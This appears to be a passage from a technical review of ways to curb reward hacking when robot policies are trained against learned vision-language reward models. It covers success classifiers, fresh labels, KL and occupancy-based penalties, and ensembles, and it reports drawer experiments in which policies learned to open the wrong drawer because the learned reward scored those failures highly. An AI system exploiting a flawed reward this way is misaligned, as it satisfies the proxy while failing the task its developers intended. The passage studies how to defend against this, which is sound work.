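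In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that, without examples of failures, the three reward models they tested ranked pairs of simple pick-and-place rollouts correctly 72 to 77 percent of the time. For tool use, the models were right 52 to 62 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. When the researchers added descriptions and videos of real failures to the prompt of a general vision-language model, its scores agreed better with people's judgments. They didn't train a robot with those scores.

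Another option is to train a success classifier for the specific task. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 labelled drawer attempts, some from policies already trained against learned rewards. With the second starting policy, using the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's gave no further benefit. This worked in simulation, where labelling takes no extra work.

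Fresh labels during training can correct errors that only appear once the policy changes. The evidence from real robots comes from classifiers for single tasks. In Singh's experiments, people labeled selected images during training, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' classifiers kept learning as the scene changed. Neither experiment tested whether fresh labels would stop a general model such as Robometer from rewarding the wrong object. The labels would also have to record which object the robot moved. In the cup-stacking experiment, a person labeled every attempt for success, but those labels only added to the reward and didn't correct Robometer's progress scores.

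The drawer experiments give little reason to rely on a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, though one is easy to add. The policies trained with Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on true completion, with an average KL divergence of 2.46 per decision compared with 2.33, so the distance didn't show which policies had learned to open the wrong drawer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for measuring distance by the states and actions a policy produces, because a small change in how it chooses actions can lead to very different states. A penalty based on this distance worked better in several reward-hacking benchmarks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty should be stronger when the learned reward correlates less with the true one. Its weight is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the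 standard deviation of the learned reward and r is the correlation. A robot developer would have to estimate r from labelled rollouts.

The case for ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement signals uncertainty, is even weaker for robot rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the value of actions when its models or annotators disagree, but its three annotators are simulated. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a robot-learning method that lowers the reward when dynamics models, not reward models, disagree.

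Ensembles also can't detect a mistake that all their members make. On the drawer task, averaging Robometer's and RoboReward-8B's scores would give wrong-drawer failures a score of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all attempts, so the check would still reject the combined reward. Penalizing disagreement would help only if the two models disagreed more about wrong-drawer failures than about other attempts.
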